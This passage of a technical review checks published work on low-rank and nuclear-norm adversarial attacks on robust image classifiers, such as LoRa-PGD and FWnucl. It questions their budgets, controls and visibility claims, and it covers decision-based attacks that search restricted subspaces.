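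The CIFAR-10 test uses the same norm and budget as the RobustBench list, so these models were tested on the kind of attack they were designed to resist, with a rank limit added. The ImageNet models were trained against ℓ∞ attacks but tested with ℓ2 attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) also uses ℓ2 attacks to measure how well ℓ∞ training carries over to unseen attacks. The mismatch affects both PGD and LoRa-PGD, so the gap between them still reflects the rank limit and the difference between their search methods.

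### How much of the damage a low-rank attack does

The clean accuracies raise a doubt about whether the scores really count all unchanged predictions, as Savostianova and colleagues define them. Rice 2020 misclassifies 11.3% of clean pictures. AutoAttack leaves 67.7% of pictures correctly classified, and ten steps of PGD should leave at least about as many. PGD's score is 69.8%, so only about two of those points can be pictures that the model got wrong before the attack and still put in the same wrong class afterwards. (The two tests used different numbers of pictures, which could shift this by a point or so.)

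PGD would then have changed the predicted class of most of the pictures the model already got wrong, about nine of the 11.3 percentage points. An attack that raises the loss on the correct label is unlikely to do that. Either the attack raised the loss on the model's own prediction instead, or the published figures are ordinary robust accuracies even though they are defined differently.

If the reported figures are ordinary accuracies, an attack's damage is the drop from clean accuracy, and the low-rank attack looks somewhat weaker than PGD. At a tenth of the maximum rank, it does 68% of PGD's damage on Wang 2023, 73% on Rebuffi 2021, 76% on Augustin 2020 and 74% on Rice 2020. At half the maximum rank, it does 98% on Augustin 2020 and 93% on the other three. On Wong 2020 and Engstrom 2019, the two ImageNet papers with a single listed model, it does 83% of PGD's damage at the lower rank and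 about 90% at the higher one.

These percentages give a rough estimate of how concentrated the gradients of robust models are. Suppose the loss is linear and errors grow in proportion to the increase in loss. Under an ℓ2 budget, a rank-three attack that keeps about 70% of the gain then implies that the three strongest patterns in each channel hold about half of the gradient's squared norm, since 0.7² is 0.49. In a matrix of random numbers, they would hold about 30%. Both assumptions are crude, but the estimate is consistent with a gradient that is moderately concentrated but not close to low-rank.

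### The ImageNet budget

Savostianova and colleagues chose an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 for ImageNet, half their CIFAR-10 budget, by what they call the usual scaling. Halving makes sense for an ℓ∞ budget, and RobustBench also goes from 8/255 on CIFAR-10 to 4/255 on ImageNet. But the ℓ2 norm adds up changes over the whole picture, and a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so changing each value by the same amount takes seven times the ℓ2 budget. With half the budget, the typical change is a fourteenth of that on CIFAR-10. This is about a sixth of the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, so if the perturbation were spread evenly, rounding would remove it when the picture was saved.

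The attacks were surprisingly effective for such a small budget. Wong 2020 classifies 55.6% of clean images correctly, and AutoAttack reduces this to 26.2% with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. PGD's score with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 is 30.4%, and accuracy is at most that under either reading of the measure. PGD therefore removed at least 25 points of accuracy and AutoAttack removed 29, even though changing every pixel value by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 norm 24 times as large as PGD's budget.

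An ℓ2 attacker could in principle get this result by concentrating the change on the most sensitive pixels. If the loss is linear with gradient g, the ℓ2 attack raises the loss by 0.25 times the ℓ2 norm of g, while the ℓ∞ attack raises it by 4/255 times the sum of g's absolute entries. These increases are equal if about 250 of the gradient's 150,528 entries have the same size and the rest are zero. If the entries instead follow a normal distribution, the ℓ∞ attack raises the loss about 19 times as much. Gradients as sparse as in the first case seem unlikely, so there is reason to suspect that the effective budget was larger than 0.25 or that something else in the set-up differed from RobustBench's. The comparison between PGD and LoRa-PGD is still valid if the same problem affected both, but the ImageNet scores need to be reproduced before they can be treated as measurements at an ℓ2 norm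 of 0.25.

### The one model where LoRa-PGD wins

In their abstract, Savostianova and colleagues write that low-rank PGD "often performs comparably to, and sometimes even outperforms" the full-rank attack. At an equal ℓ2 norm, the first half is fair if a gap of one to five points counts as comparable. The second half holds for one model, the standard CIFAR-10 network. There LoRa-PGD beats PGD in seven of 15 settings, all at 30% of the maximum rank or more. Its best score is 0.9%, from the transfer start at half the maximum rank, against 1.8% for PGD. On the standard ImageNet model the best it manages is a tie, at 0.3%. (They also compare the attacks at an equal nuclear norm, which suits LoRa-PGD much better.)

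The difference of 45 pictures on the CIFAR-10 model is larger than the noise in the search. For a standard model, the transfer and warm-up starts use the same FGSM perturbation, so the two sets of results are in effect an accidental repeat of one experiment. They differ by at most 0.1 points, or about five pictures.

RobustBench gives this model an accuracy of 0.00% under attack at the same ℓ2 budget, so practically every picture has a successful perturbation within that budget. If the published scores are ordinary accuracies, PGD failed to find one for 1.8% of the pictures. If the scores count unchanged predictions, as defined, the 45 pictures may not have been successes in the usual sense. The model misclassifies 5.2% of clean pictures, or about 260 of the 5,000, and LoRa-PGD might only have moved more of these from one wrong class to another than PGD did.

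A coarse step size could explain why PGD missed some adversarial perturbations. In Savostianova and colleagues' printed formula, every PGD step has length τ, the whole norm budget, so the search can keep jumping past a good perturbation. LoRa-PGD can settle on one because its steps get smaller. If their code follows the formula, part of the difference they measured between the attacks comes from LoRa-PGD's better step schedule. Running PGD with shrinking steps would be an easy way to check this.

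On the adversarially trained models, the PGD baseline beat LoRa-PGD in every comparison, even though it was supposedly weaker. Tuning PGD better could only widen the gap.

### Against AutoAttack and the current leaders

On the four robust CIFAR-10 models, accuracy under PGD is 1.3 to 2.5 points higher than the RobustBench figures. Accuracy under LoRa-PGD is 2.0 to 3.4 points higher than those figures at half the maximum rank, and 4.5 to 7.0 points higher at a tenth of it. Testing a defence with only a low-rank attack would therefore overestimate its robustness by several points. The ImageNet figures can't be compared in this way because they are for a different norm.

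A weaker attack could still be useful alongside a stronger one if it broke pictures that the stronger one missed. In an example from Croce and colleagues, PGD leaves 29 of 50 pictures correctly classified by a CIFAR-10 model under an ℓ∞ budget. AutoAttack's first component leaves 27, and its second breaks one more, leaving 26. Savostianova and colleagues report only separate totals for PGD and LoRa-PGD, so we can't tell whether LoRa-PGD fooled any robust model on a picture where PGD had failed. The most useful number for deciding whether to add a low-rank attack to a test suite would be the count of pictures that survive AutoAttack but not LoRa-PGD.

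Such additions could be useful because AutoAttack sometimes overestimates a model's robustness. The RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 lists one model, built around a neural differential equation, at 71.3% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 64.2% under the best known attack, which included perturbations generated on a related model. The accuracy of another model, which has an unusual activation function, falls from 18.5% to 7.4% with more restarts. The notes explaining these corrections attribute them to better losses, restarts, transferred perturbations and gradient approximations, but not to any low-rank attack.

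The experiment includes both older models and some that rank near the top of RobustBench. In spring 2026, the larger Wang 2023 network still led the ℓ2 list for CIFAR-10, with 84.97% accuracy under attack, and the smaller one was third. Liu 2023's largest network was second on ImageNet with 59.56%, just behind another network of the same design with 59.68%. The leader of the ℓ∞ list for CIFAR-10, with 73.71%, was a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The Rice, Wong and Engstrom models were far down their lists.

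The newest entries in these lists date from 2024, and better results have since been published. Wu, Song and colleagues report 86.06% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and 74.97% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, both under AutoAttack, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Their models are vision transformers, which split an image into small square patches and learn how the patches relate, and were trained largely on synthetic images. Nobody seems to have tried a rank-limited attack on these models.

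### Tests still to run

The most obvious omission from Savostianova and colleagues' tests is the ℓ∞ norm. Croce and colleagues list 76 CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ and only 21 under ℓ2, so most published robustness figures are for the untested norm. The test results probably don't carry over to ℓ∞, because a rank limit can weaken an attack much more under that norm.

Running both attacks for more steps could also widen or narrow the gap. Ten steps are few for an attack that has to find good factors as well as use them, but PGD would gain from extra steps too. Random restarts, with each attack keeping its best result for each picture, would show how much of the gap comes from unlucky starts. Testing a range of budgets would show how much more norm a low-rank attack needs to match PGD, which is more informative than a difference in scores at a single budget.

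The choice of models also excludes the defences against which a low-rank attack has the best chance of outperforming an unstructured one. RobustBench accepts only models that give the same output every time, have usable gradients and don't solve an optimisation problem while classifying. The matrix-estimation defence that worried Kazemi and colleagues deletes pixels at random, so it would fail at least the first condition. An experiment on RobustBench models therefore can't show whether low-rank perturbations defeat it.

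## What changes when the budget is set in nuclear norm?

When both attacks had the same ℓ2 norm, LoRa-PGD was weaker than PGD on every adversarially trained model, and weakest at the lowest rank. Savostianova and colleagues also scaled each LoRa-PGD perturbation until its nuclear norm equalled that of PGD's perturbation. In this comparison, LoRa-PGD was stronger than PGD on all ten models at every rank tested, and on the eight robust models it was strongest at the lowest rank.

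The table again gives the percentage of predictions that stayed the same. PGD has the same ℓ2 budget in both comparisons. The equal-ℓ2 figures come from the warm-up start.

| Model | LoRa-PGD at 10% rank, equal ℓ2 norm | LoRa-PGD at 10% rank, equal nuclear norm | LoRa-PGD at 50% rank, equal nuclear norm | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang 2023 | 88.3 | 71.8 | 82.2 | 85.0 |
| Rebuffi 2021 | 83.3 | 67.9 | 77.9 | 80.1 |
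| Augustin 2020 | 84.4 | 67.5 | 77.1 | 81.3 |
| Rice 2020 | 74.7 | 50.8 | 65.1 | 69.8 |
| Wong 2020 | 34.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 30.4 |
| Liu 2023 | 69.2 | 56.8 | 62.4 | 67.5 |
| Engstrom 2019 | 46.0 | 26.5 | 32.2 | 42.5 |
| Salman 2020 | 44.0 | 23.7 | 29.6 | 39.9 |

On Rice 2020, the lowest-rank attack goes from 4.9 points worse than PGD to 19 points better when the budget is set in nuclear norm. Savostianova and colleagues explain that a full-rank attack must spread its nuclear norm over many singular values, while a low-rank attack can make relatively larger changes to a few sensitive ones. But at equal nuclear norm, the low-rank perturbation can also be larger overall in ℓ2, and a larger perturbation would probably do more damage whatever its rank.

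### A lower rank allows a larger perturbation

The gradient in the earlier example has singular values 4, 2, 2 and 1. The best perturbation of Frobenius norm ε gains 5ε. Its singular values are 0.8ε, 0.4ε, 0.4ε and 0.2ε, so its nuclear norm is 1.8ε. A rank-one attacker with the same nuclear norm budget puts all 1.8ε on the strongest pattern and gains 4 × 1.8ε = 7.2ε. This rank-one perturbation also has a Frobenius norm of 1.8ε, which is 80% larger than that of the first perturbation.

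The table extends the example to other ranks. In each row, the perturbation is the gradient truncated to the given rank and scaled to a nuclear norm of 1.8ε. The last column gives the gain of an unrestricted attacker with the same Frobenius norm as that row's perturbation.

| Rank | Gain | Frobenius norm | Unrestricted gain at that Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2ε | 1.80ε | 9.0ε |
| 2 | 6.0ε | 1.34ε | 6.7ε |
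| 3 | 5.4ε | 1.10ε | 5.5ε |
| 4 | 5.0ε | 1.00ε | 5.0ε |

The gain falls as the rank rises, just as LoRa-PGD's success does. But in every row, an unrestricted attacker with the same Frobenius norm gains at least as much. The rank-one attack gets 80% of the unrestricted gain, the same share as when both had a Frobenius norm of ε.

A general bound follows from the definition of effective rank, the squared ratio of nuclear norm to Frobenius norm. Let δ be an unstructured perturbation of effective rank k, and let D be a perturbation of rank at most r with the same nuclear norm. Then

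√k · ‖δ‖ = nuclear norm of δ = nuclear norm of D ≤ √r · ‖D‖,

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. Dividing by √r gives

‖D‖ ≥ √(k/r) · ‖δ‖.

In the example, k is 3.24 and r is 1, so D must be at least 1.8 times as large as δ, and it is exactly 1.8 times as large. When k is smaller than r, the bound is below 1 and doesn't show that D is larger. The exact ratio is √(k/k′), where k′ is the effective rank of D, so D is larger than δ whenever k′ is lower than k. The bound also holds for a colour image if k is the effective rank calculated from the channels' average nuclear norm and the ℓ2 norm of the whole image.

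Their explanation is also partly misleading, because an attacker with a nuclear-norm budget and no rank limit doesn't have to spread it over many singular values. For a linear loss, the best perturbation has rank one even without a rank limit. PGD spreads its nuclear norm because it maximises the loss within an ℓ2 budget, which doesn't penalise spreading. LoRa-PGD's decline at higher ranks is also due to its search, since loosening the rank limit can't weaken the best attack of a given nuclear norm.

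### How large were the matched perturbations?

Savostianova and colleagues don't report the ℓ2 norms of the attacks matched in nuclear norm, but we can estimate them from other published figures. In *Minimally Distorted Structured Adversarial Attacks*, the journal version of the FWnucl work, Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2022) measured the perturbations that AutoAttack makes under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained against ℓ2 attacks, the successful perturbations had a mean nuclear norm of 1.05 per channel, which corresponds to an effective rank of about 13 out of 32. Two larger networks gave nearly the same figure.

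If PGD's perturbations in the LoRa-PGD experiment were similar, a rank-three attack with the same nuclear norm had an ℓ2 norm at least √(13/3) ≈ 2.1 times as large, or about 1.05 instead of 0.5. The accuracy scores also suggest that the nuclear-matched attack exceeded the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. RobustBench lists Wang 2023 at 83.7% accuracy under AutoAttack with that budget, while the nuclear-matched attack lowers it to 71.8%. It would be surprising if ten steps of a simple attack had found so many perturbations within the budget that AutoAttack missed.

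The ResNet-18 can also stand in for Rice 2020, because the two models have similar accuracy on clean images (90.0% and 88.7%) and under AutoAttack at 0.5 (66.6% and 67.7%). On the ResNet-18, ordinary ℓ2 PGD leaves 69.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 and 41.0% at 1.0. Linear interpolation gives 50.8%, LoRa-PGD's best result on Rice 2020, at a budget of about 0.83. So an unstructured attack would probably need a smaller ℓ2 norm than the low-rank attack to reduce accuracy by the same amount. This estimate is rough because the effective rank comes from one experiment and the accuracy from a different model, but it suggests that the larger ℓ2 norm of LoRa-PGD's perturbations can account for its whole advantage.

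Attacks matched in nuclear norm evidently had a larger ℓ2 norm even at half the maximum rank, where the bound is too weak to guarantee it. On Rice 2020, LoRa-PGD at that rank leaves 71.1% to 71.7% of predictions unchanged at an equal ℓ2 norm, depending on the start, and 65.1% at an equal nuclear norm. The attack and the rank limit are the same in both cases, so the additional damage most likely comes from a larger ℓ2 norm.

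### FWnucl and its missing control

FWnucl had a larger effect. In a 2020 preprint, Kazemi and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, running each attack for 20 steps. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Network | Clean | PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | FWnucl, radius 1 | FWnucl, radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.25 | 49.95 | 44.28 | 3.06 |
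| Wide ResNet | 85.10 | 52.49 | 43.16 | 2.82 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.03 | 53.01 | 40.97 | 2.64 |

Random starts made the attack stronger still, leaving 34.64% on ResNet-18 at radius 1 and 0.45% at radius 3.

The radius-3 result can't be credited to low rank, because the perturbations on ResNet-18 had a mean ℓ2 norm of 3.37, twice PGD's 1.68. The radius-1 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank either, although FWnucl did more damage than PGD with a mean ℓ2 norm of only 1.38. This PGD had an ℓ∞ budget, which limits the change to each pixel separately, so it changes nearly every pixel by nearly the full amount, including pixels that hardly affect the loss. FWnucl differs from it both in producing low-rank perturbations and in being free to concentrate the change.

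To separate them, a researcher needs an unstructured ℓ2 attack of equal ℓ2 norm on the same model. The 2020 preprint has no such control, but the journal version comes close to providing one. It lists attacks on an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 with the same clean accuracy of 81.25%:

| Attack | ℓ2 norm | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 1.68 | 49.95 |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget | 1.0 | 41.05 |
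| FWnucl, radius 1 | about 1.4 | 38.04 |
| AutoAttack, ℓ2 budget | 1.0 | 27.36 |

(The norms of PGD's ℓ∞ attack and FWnucl come from the preprint, as does PGD's 49.95%. FWnucl's score differs from both preprint figures because it used random starts but only ten steps.)

AutoAttack lowers accuracy about 11 percentage points further than FWnucl does, with a smaller ℓ2 norm. Even the lowest accuracy reported for FWnucl at this radius, 34.64%, is well above AutoAttack's. Plain ℓ2 PGD is also stronger than ℓ∞ PGD here, though its perturbations have only 60% of the ℓ2 norm. An unstructured attack can therefore have the same kind of advantage over ℓ∞ PGD as FWnucl, without favoring low rank.

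The control is even cleaner for networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, because the journal version reports norms and accuracies together for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The norms are averaged over successful attacks on ResNet-18, and the nuclear norms are per channel.

| Attack | Mean ℓ2 norm | Mean nuclear norm | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 65.7 |
| AutoAttack, ℓ2 budget 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.09 | 33.7 |
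| FWnucl, radius 1 | 1.64 | 1.01 | 32.6 |

The first and last rows have nearly equal nuclear norms, but FWnucl leaves half as much accuracy as the other attack. The last two rows have nearly equal accuracy, but FWnucl needs 64% more ℓ2 norm than AutoAttack and half the nuclear norm. So which attack looks more efficient depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation.

Like AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, plain PGD beats FWnucl on this network, even though it is a single attack. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 reduces ResNet-18's accuracy to 18.9%, compared with 33.3% for FWnucl at radius 1, even though FWnucl's perturbations are slightly larger. Results on the other two networks are almost the same.

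FWnucl's radius applies to each channel separately, so it is not equivalent to an ℓ2 budget of the same size. Three channels that each have a nuclear norm of 1 can have a combined ℓ2 norm of up to √3, or about 1.73, and FWnucl's perturbations come close to that limit because each channel is nearly rank one. This is easy to miss in the tables published by Kazemi and colleagues, which list FWnucl at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 next to ℓ2 attacks with the same budgets. At 1.0 the scores are almost identical, 33.31% for FWnucl and 33.37% for AutoAttack, but FWnucl's perturbations are larger in ℓ2 norm.

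No one has published these models' accuracy under an unstructured ℓ2 attack at a norm near 3.37. AutoAttack leaves the ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 with only 9.6% accuracy at a norm of 1.5, so 3% accuracy at more than twice that norm would not be surprising.

Kazemi and colleagues also ran projected gradient descent over the same nuclear-norm ball, and it was much less effective than FWnucl. It left the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 with 78.4% accuracy at radius 1 and 74.5% at radius 3, while FWnucl left it with 44.3% and 3.1%. Both attacks are allowed the same perturbations, so the gap comes from how they search. An attacker with a nuclear-norm budget evidently needs a method suited to it, and a poor result from another method is little evidence that the model is robust.

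The group version of FWnucl, which confines the change to blocks of the image, is even less efficient in ℓ2 norm than ordinary FWnucl. With a radius of 3, it leaves the ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 with 34.6% accuracy at a mean ℓ2 norm of 2.02, while AutoAttack leaves about the same accuracy at an ℓ2 norm of 1.0. But group FWnucl changes only about 225 of the 1,024 pixels, whereas AutoAttack and ordinary FWnucl change almost all of them. This could be useful to an attacker who can alter only part of an image.

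### The ImageNet claim

Kazemi and colleagues claim in their abstract that structured attacks reduce an adversarially trained ImageNet model's accuracy to near zero with half the ℓ2 distortion of PGD. They made the same claim in the 2021 version. The supporting figures come from running each attack for 100 steps on 4,000 images. The model was a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, with a clean accuracy of 50.0%.

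| Attack | Mean ℓ2 norm | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FWnucl, radius 1 | 1.45 | 38.3 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 2/255 | 2.97 | 42.1 |
| FWnucl, radius 3 | 3.82 | 16.8 |
| FWnucl, radius 5 | 5.80 | 6.6 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 5.90 | 34.5 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 11.69 | 18.9 |

"Half" is accurate, since FWnucl's ℓ2 norm of 5.80 is 49.6% of PGD's 11.69. "Near zero" slightly overstates the drop, since accuracy is still 6.6%. The larger weakness is again that PGD had an ℓ∞ budget. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 12.2, and PGD used 96% of that. At nearly equal ℓ2 norms, 5.80 for FWnucl and 5.90 for PGD, FWnucl leaves accuracy 28 points lower, but an ℓ2 version of PGD might do so too.

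The closest control is a different ResNet-50, trained against ℓ2 attacks, which Kazemi and colleagues tested on 10,000 images. Its clean accuracy is 63.7%. FWnucl at radius 1 leaves 54.2%, AutoAttack leaves 53.7% at an ℓ2 norm of 1.0, and PGD leaves 55.0% at 1.5. If FWnucl's perturbations again had an ℓ2 norm of about 1.45, AutoAttack lowered accuracy slightly more with a smaller perturbation, and PGD was roughly level with FWnucl. Restricting perturbations to low rank may therefore weaken the attack less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. However, these perturbations are much smaller than those behind the headline claim. FWnucl also leaves more accuracy at radius 1.5 (57.9%) than at radius 1, although the larger ball contains the smaller one, so either the search failed or the number is a misprint.

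### Defences that rely on low rank

There is a better reason to use a nuclear-norm budget against ME-Net, the defence that deletes random pixels and fills them in by matrix estimation. A low-rank perturbation might survive that step, although ME-Net's network has trained on such reconstructions. Kazemi and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10, with the following accuracies in per cent:

| Network | PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | FWnucl, radius 1 | FWnucl, radius 3 | Radius 1, random starts | Radius 3, random starts |
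|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.99 | 29.66 | 4.01 | 29.66 | 4.01 |
| Wide ResNet | 12.73 | 40.09 | 16.04 | 24.16 | 4.07 |
| ResNet-50 | 9.14 | 47.66 | 17.81 | 28.49 | 4.09 |

The results don't support the idea. PGD nearly defeats ME-Net with unstructured perturbations, without relying on low rank, and FWnucl at radius 1 is much weaker. On the adversarially trained networks, FWnucl was the stronger attack. FWnucl's norms against ME-Net are not published, but if they resembled those on the adversarially trained networks, its ℓ2 norm at radius 1 was about a fifth below PGD's. That difference seems too small to explain gaps of 11 to 39 points. FWnucl overtakes PGD on all three networks only at radius 3 with random starts, where its perturbations are probably about twice as large.

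A problem with the gradients may have affected both attacks. The reconstruction step is not differentiable, and Kazemi and colleagues don't explain how their attacks obtained gradients through it. On MNIST, one-step FGSM reduces an ME-Net model's accuracy to 46%, while 20-step PGD reduces it only to 75%. The journal version interprets this as gradient masking, meaning the model's gradients mislead the attacker. FWnucl depends on the same gradients, so its weak results on ME-Net might also understate what a low-rank perturbation could do. A fair test would approximate the reconstruction with a differentiable function, average the gradient over many random deletions, and give both attacks the same ℓ2 norm.

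Kazemi and colleagues also attacked models with certified robustness. These models use randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The margin of the vote determines an ℓ2 radius within which the prediction can't change. A ResNet-18 had a certified accuracy of 52.3% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, but FWnucl with a nuclear radius of 0.25 reduced its accuracy to 48.7%. This is consistent with the guarantee because a nuclear norm of 0.25 in each channel allows the whole perturbation an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.43, well beyond the certified radius.

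### Does the nuclear norm measure visibility?

The budget is meant to keep the change inconspicuous, so the extra ℓ2 norm of a low-rank attack wouldn't matter much if attacks of equal nuclear norm were equally visible. Savostianova and colleagues claim roughly this. They inspected CIFAR-10 images perturbed by PGD and LoRa-PGD, at equal ℓ2 norm and at equal nuclear norm, and found the perturbations similarly imperceptible at every rank. They conclude that, for a fixed norm budget, concentrating a perturbation on a few singular values doesn't make it easier to see.

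Their evidence is their own visual inspection, illustrated with examples made against the Wang 2023 model, and they report no test with independent viewers. The pictures are tiny and the changes faint. By the estimate above, a matched rank-three perturbation changes a typical value by about five of the 255 steps in an image file, compared with a little over two for PGD. Both changes could be too faint to notice even if one is more visible than the other, and the difference might show at a larger budget or on a larger screen.

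They also argue that the nuclear norm is preferable in theory because it measures a perturbation in the spectral domain, while pixel norms measure it in the pixel domain. But the ℓ2 norm is also a function of the singular values, so this doesn't single out the nuclear norm. The two differ in that, for a fixed ℓ2 norm, the nuclear norm is larger when the change is spread evenly over more patterns. Singular values are also not frequencies, contrary to what Savostianova and colleagues suggest, because a checkerboard has rank one but the highest possible spatial frequency.

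Kazemi and colleagues argue more modestly that a nuclear-norm attack may allow larger changes that viewers take for natural blur, citing behavioural research showing that pixel norms match human perception poorly. That research is a good reason to doubt the ℓ2 norm as a measure of visibility, but it doesn't show that the nuclear norm is better. Kazemi and colleagues set their own visibility thresholds by looking at examples. On ImageNet they put the limit at radius 10. On CIFAR-10 they found all the attacked images perceptually identical to the originals at radius 1, but the attacks that cut accuracy to 3% used radius 3.

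They also give some evidence that doesn't rely on human judgment, using the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small windows of two images, and equals 1 when the images are identical. On 1,000 ImageNet images, FWnucl at radius 3 leaves 24.9% accuracy with an SSIM of 0.99, while AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 leaves 25.2% with an SSIM of 0.89. The text describes FWnucl's accuracy as 23% lower, which these figures contradict. FWnucl's perturbations had less than a third of AutoAttack's ℓ2 norm, so their higher similarity may have nothing to do with rank.

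The CIFAR-10 figures are more informative, but they need a correction. On a wide ResNet with an improved form of adversarial training, AutoAttack's perturbations with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 have a reported mean ℓ2 norm of only 0.54, although the norm is normally about 1.7 at this budget. AutoAttack changed the outcome on 32% of the images, and 32% of 1.7 is 0.54, so the average seems to count the remaining images as unperturbed. The same flaw must raise the reported SSIM, since an unchanged image scores 1.

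We can reverse the correction if we assume that only the successfully attacked images changed. At an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, AutoAttack's perturbations then have a mean ℓ2 norm of about 3.35 and an SSIM of about 0.83, instead of the reported 2.32 and 0.88. FWnucl at radius 3 has an ℓ2 norm of 3.54 and an SSIM of 0.89. The figures are almost the same for a second model that was trained differently.

At a similar ℓ2 norm, FWnucl's perturbations disturb the image less as measured by SSIM. This is the best published support for the idea that low-rank changes are harder to see, and it is stronger than Kazemi and colleagues realised, because the flawed averages made AutoAttack look better than it was. But SSIM only approximates human judgement, and the comparison is with an ℓ∞ attack. Kazemi and colleagues publish no SSIM figures for unstructured ℓ2 attacks, which also concentrate their changes on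 the pixels that matter most to the model.

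## Does a restricted search help an attacker who cannot see gradients?

Restricting the form of a perturbation can't raise the maximum loss at a given norm budget, so it can only help an attacker whose search falls short of that maximum. Attackers who can't see gradients usually fall far short. They have to send altered images to the model and infer from its outputs which changes bring them closer to an error. Score-based attacks can use the model's class probabilities, while decision-based attacks have only the predicted label.

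HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA) is a common decision-based attack. It starts from a picture that already has a wrong label and brings it closer to the original in repeated rounds:

1. Move the picture straight towards the original until the label is about to change back. The picture now lies on the decision boundary.
2. Add many small random changes to it, one at a time, and query the model about each. Average these changes, with a plus sign if the wrong label remains and a minus sign if it disappears. The average is an estimate of the gradient direction, which leads away from the boundary.
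3. Take a step in that direction and return to step 1.

### The noise in an estimated direction

Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, point out that the second step uses most of the queries, and they calculate how accurate its result is. Suppose a picture has d pixel values and the attacker tests B random directions, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. Each answer reveals only whether the gradient's component along that direction is positive or negative. The estimate is the sum of the directions with those signs. Its cosine similarity with the true gradient (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) equals the sum of the B components' absolute values, as shares of the gradient's length, divided by √B. In a high-dimensional space, such a component averages about 0.8/√d in absolute value, so the expected similarity is about

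0.8 √(B/d).

A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so after 100 queries the estimated gradient has a similarity of only 0.02 to the true one. An attacker who sees scores could weight each direction by the size of its component, which raises the constant factor in the similarity from 0.8 to 1, but the similarity stays low mainly because there are so many dimensions.

Now suppose the attacker draws all the directions from a fixed subspace V with k dimensions. Let a be the share of the gradient's length that remains after projection onto V. The expected similarity becomes

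0.8 a √(B/k).

Searching fewer dimensions raises the similarity, but losing the part of the gradient outside V lowers it. The subspace therefore helps only if a exceeds √(k/d), meaning that V contains more than k/d of the gradient's squared length. A random subspace contains about k/d of it, so the two effects cancel.

Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, give an intuitive argument for searching a subspace. A limited number of random vectors spread more evenly in fewer dimensions, so their components perpendicular to the gradient cancel better. This is right about the components inside the subspace, but it leaves out the part of the gradient outside it, so the argument works only if the subspace is well chosen.

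For a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions, Li, Xu and colleagues report a = 0.5. By their formula, this doubles the similarity from 0.02 to 0.04, the same gain as making four times as many queries. (They give 0.06, but that would need a = 0.75.) Unlike a search of the full space, a search of V has a ceiling, because no estimate drawn from V can have a similarity above a, however many queries the attacker makes.

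They tested three subspaces of this size. The first contains coarse 56 by 56 patterns enlarged to full size, and the second contains low-frequency patterns. The third comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which here finds the directions that best account for the gradients of other models. The table shows the percentage of 50 attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-18 that reached a mean squared error of 0.001, equivalent to an ℓ2 distance of about 12. The attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, which takes larger changes than producing just any wrong label.

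| Queries | HSJA, full space | Coarse patterns | Low frequencies | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16 | 40 | 42 | 36 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 74 | 76 | 74 |
| 20,000 | 84 | 98 | 96 | 98 |

The restricted searches lead by 20 to 26 points at first and by 12 to 14 at the end. At a looser error limit of 0.01, all four versions reach 100% after 20,000 queries. This is consistent with the restriction mainly saving queries.

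### What a fixed subspace costs

The ceiling matters even to an attacker who knows the gradient exactly. Godfrey and colleagues ran PGD inside random subspaces and found that its success depended on the norm budget and the dimension only through the combination

ε (dim V / dim X)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here X is the whole input space, and the budget limits the ℓp norm, so q = 2 for ℓ2 and q = 1 for ℓ∞.

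A linear model with two classes is enough to derive this. Let its score be wᵀx + b, with the sign of the score as the predicted class, and let the attacker change only k of the d pixel values. Write w_V for the list of the k weights on those pixels. By Hölder's inequality, a perturbation of ℓp norm ε can change the score by at most

ε ‖w_V‖_q,

and some perturbation achieves this. The attack succeeds if that amount is at least the absolute value of the original score.

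The q-th power of ‖w_V‖_q is a sum of k terms, one per available pixel. If the k pixels are a random selection, this sum is on average k/d of the same sum over all d pixels. When k is large, it rarely strays far from its average, so

‖w_V‖_q ≈ (k/d)^(1/q) ‖w‖_q.

The attack therefore succeeds when the original score is at most about ε (k/d)^(1/q) ‖w‖_q. Since the weights and the picture are fixed, success depends only on ε (k/d)^(1/q), the combination that Godfrey and colleagues found.

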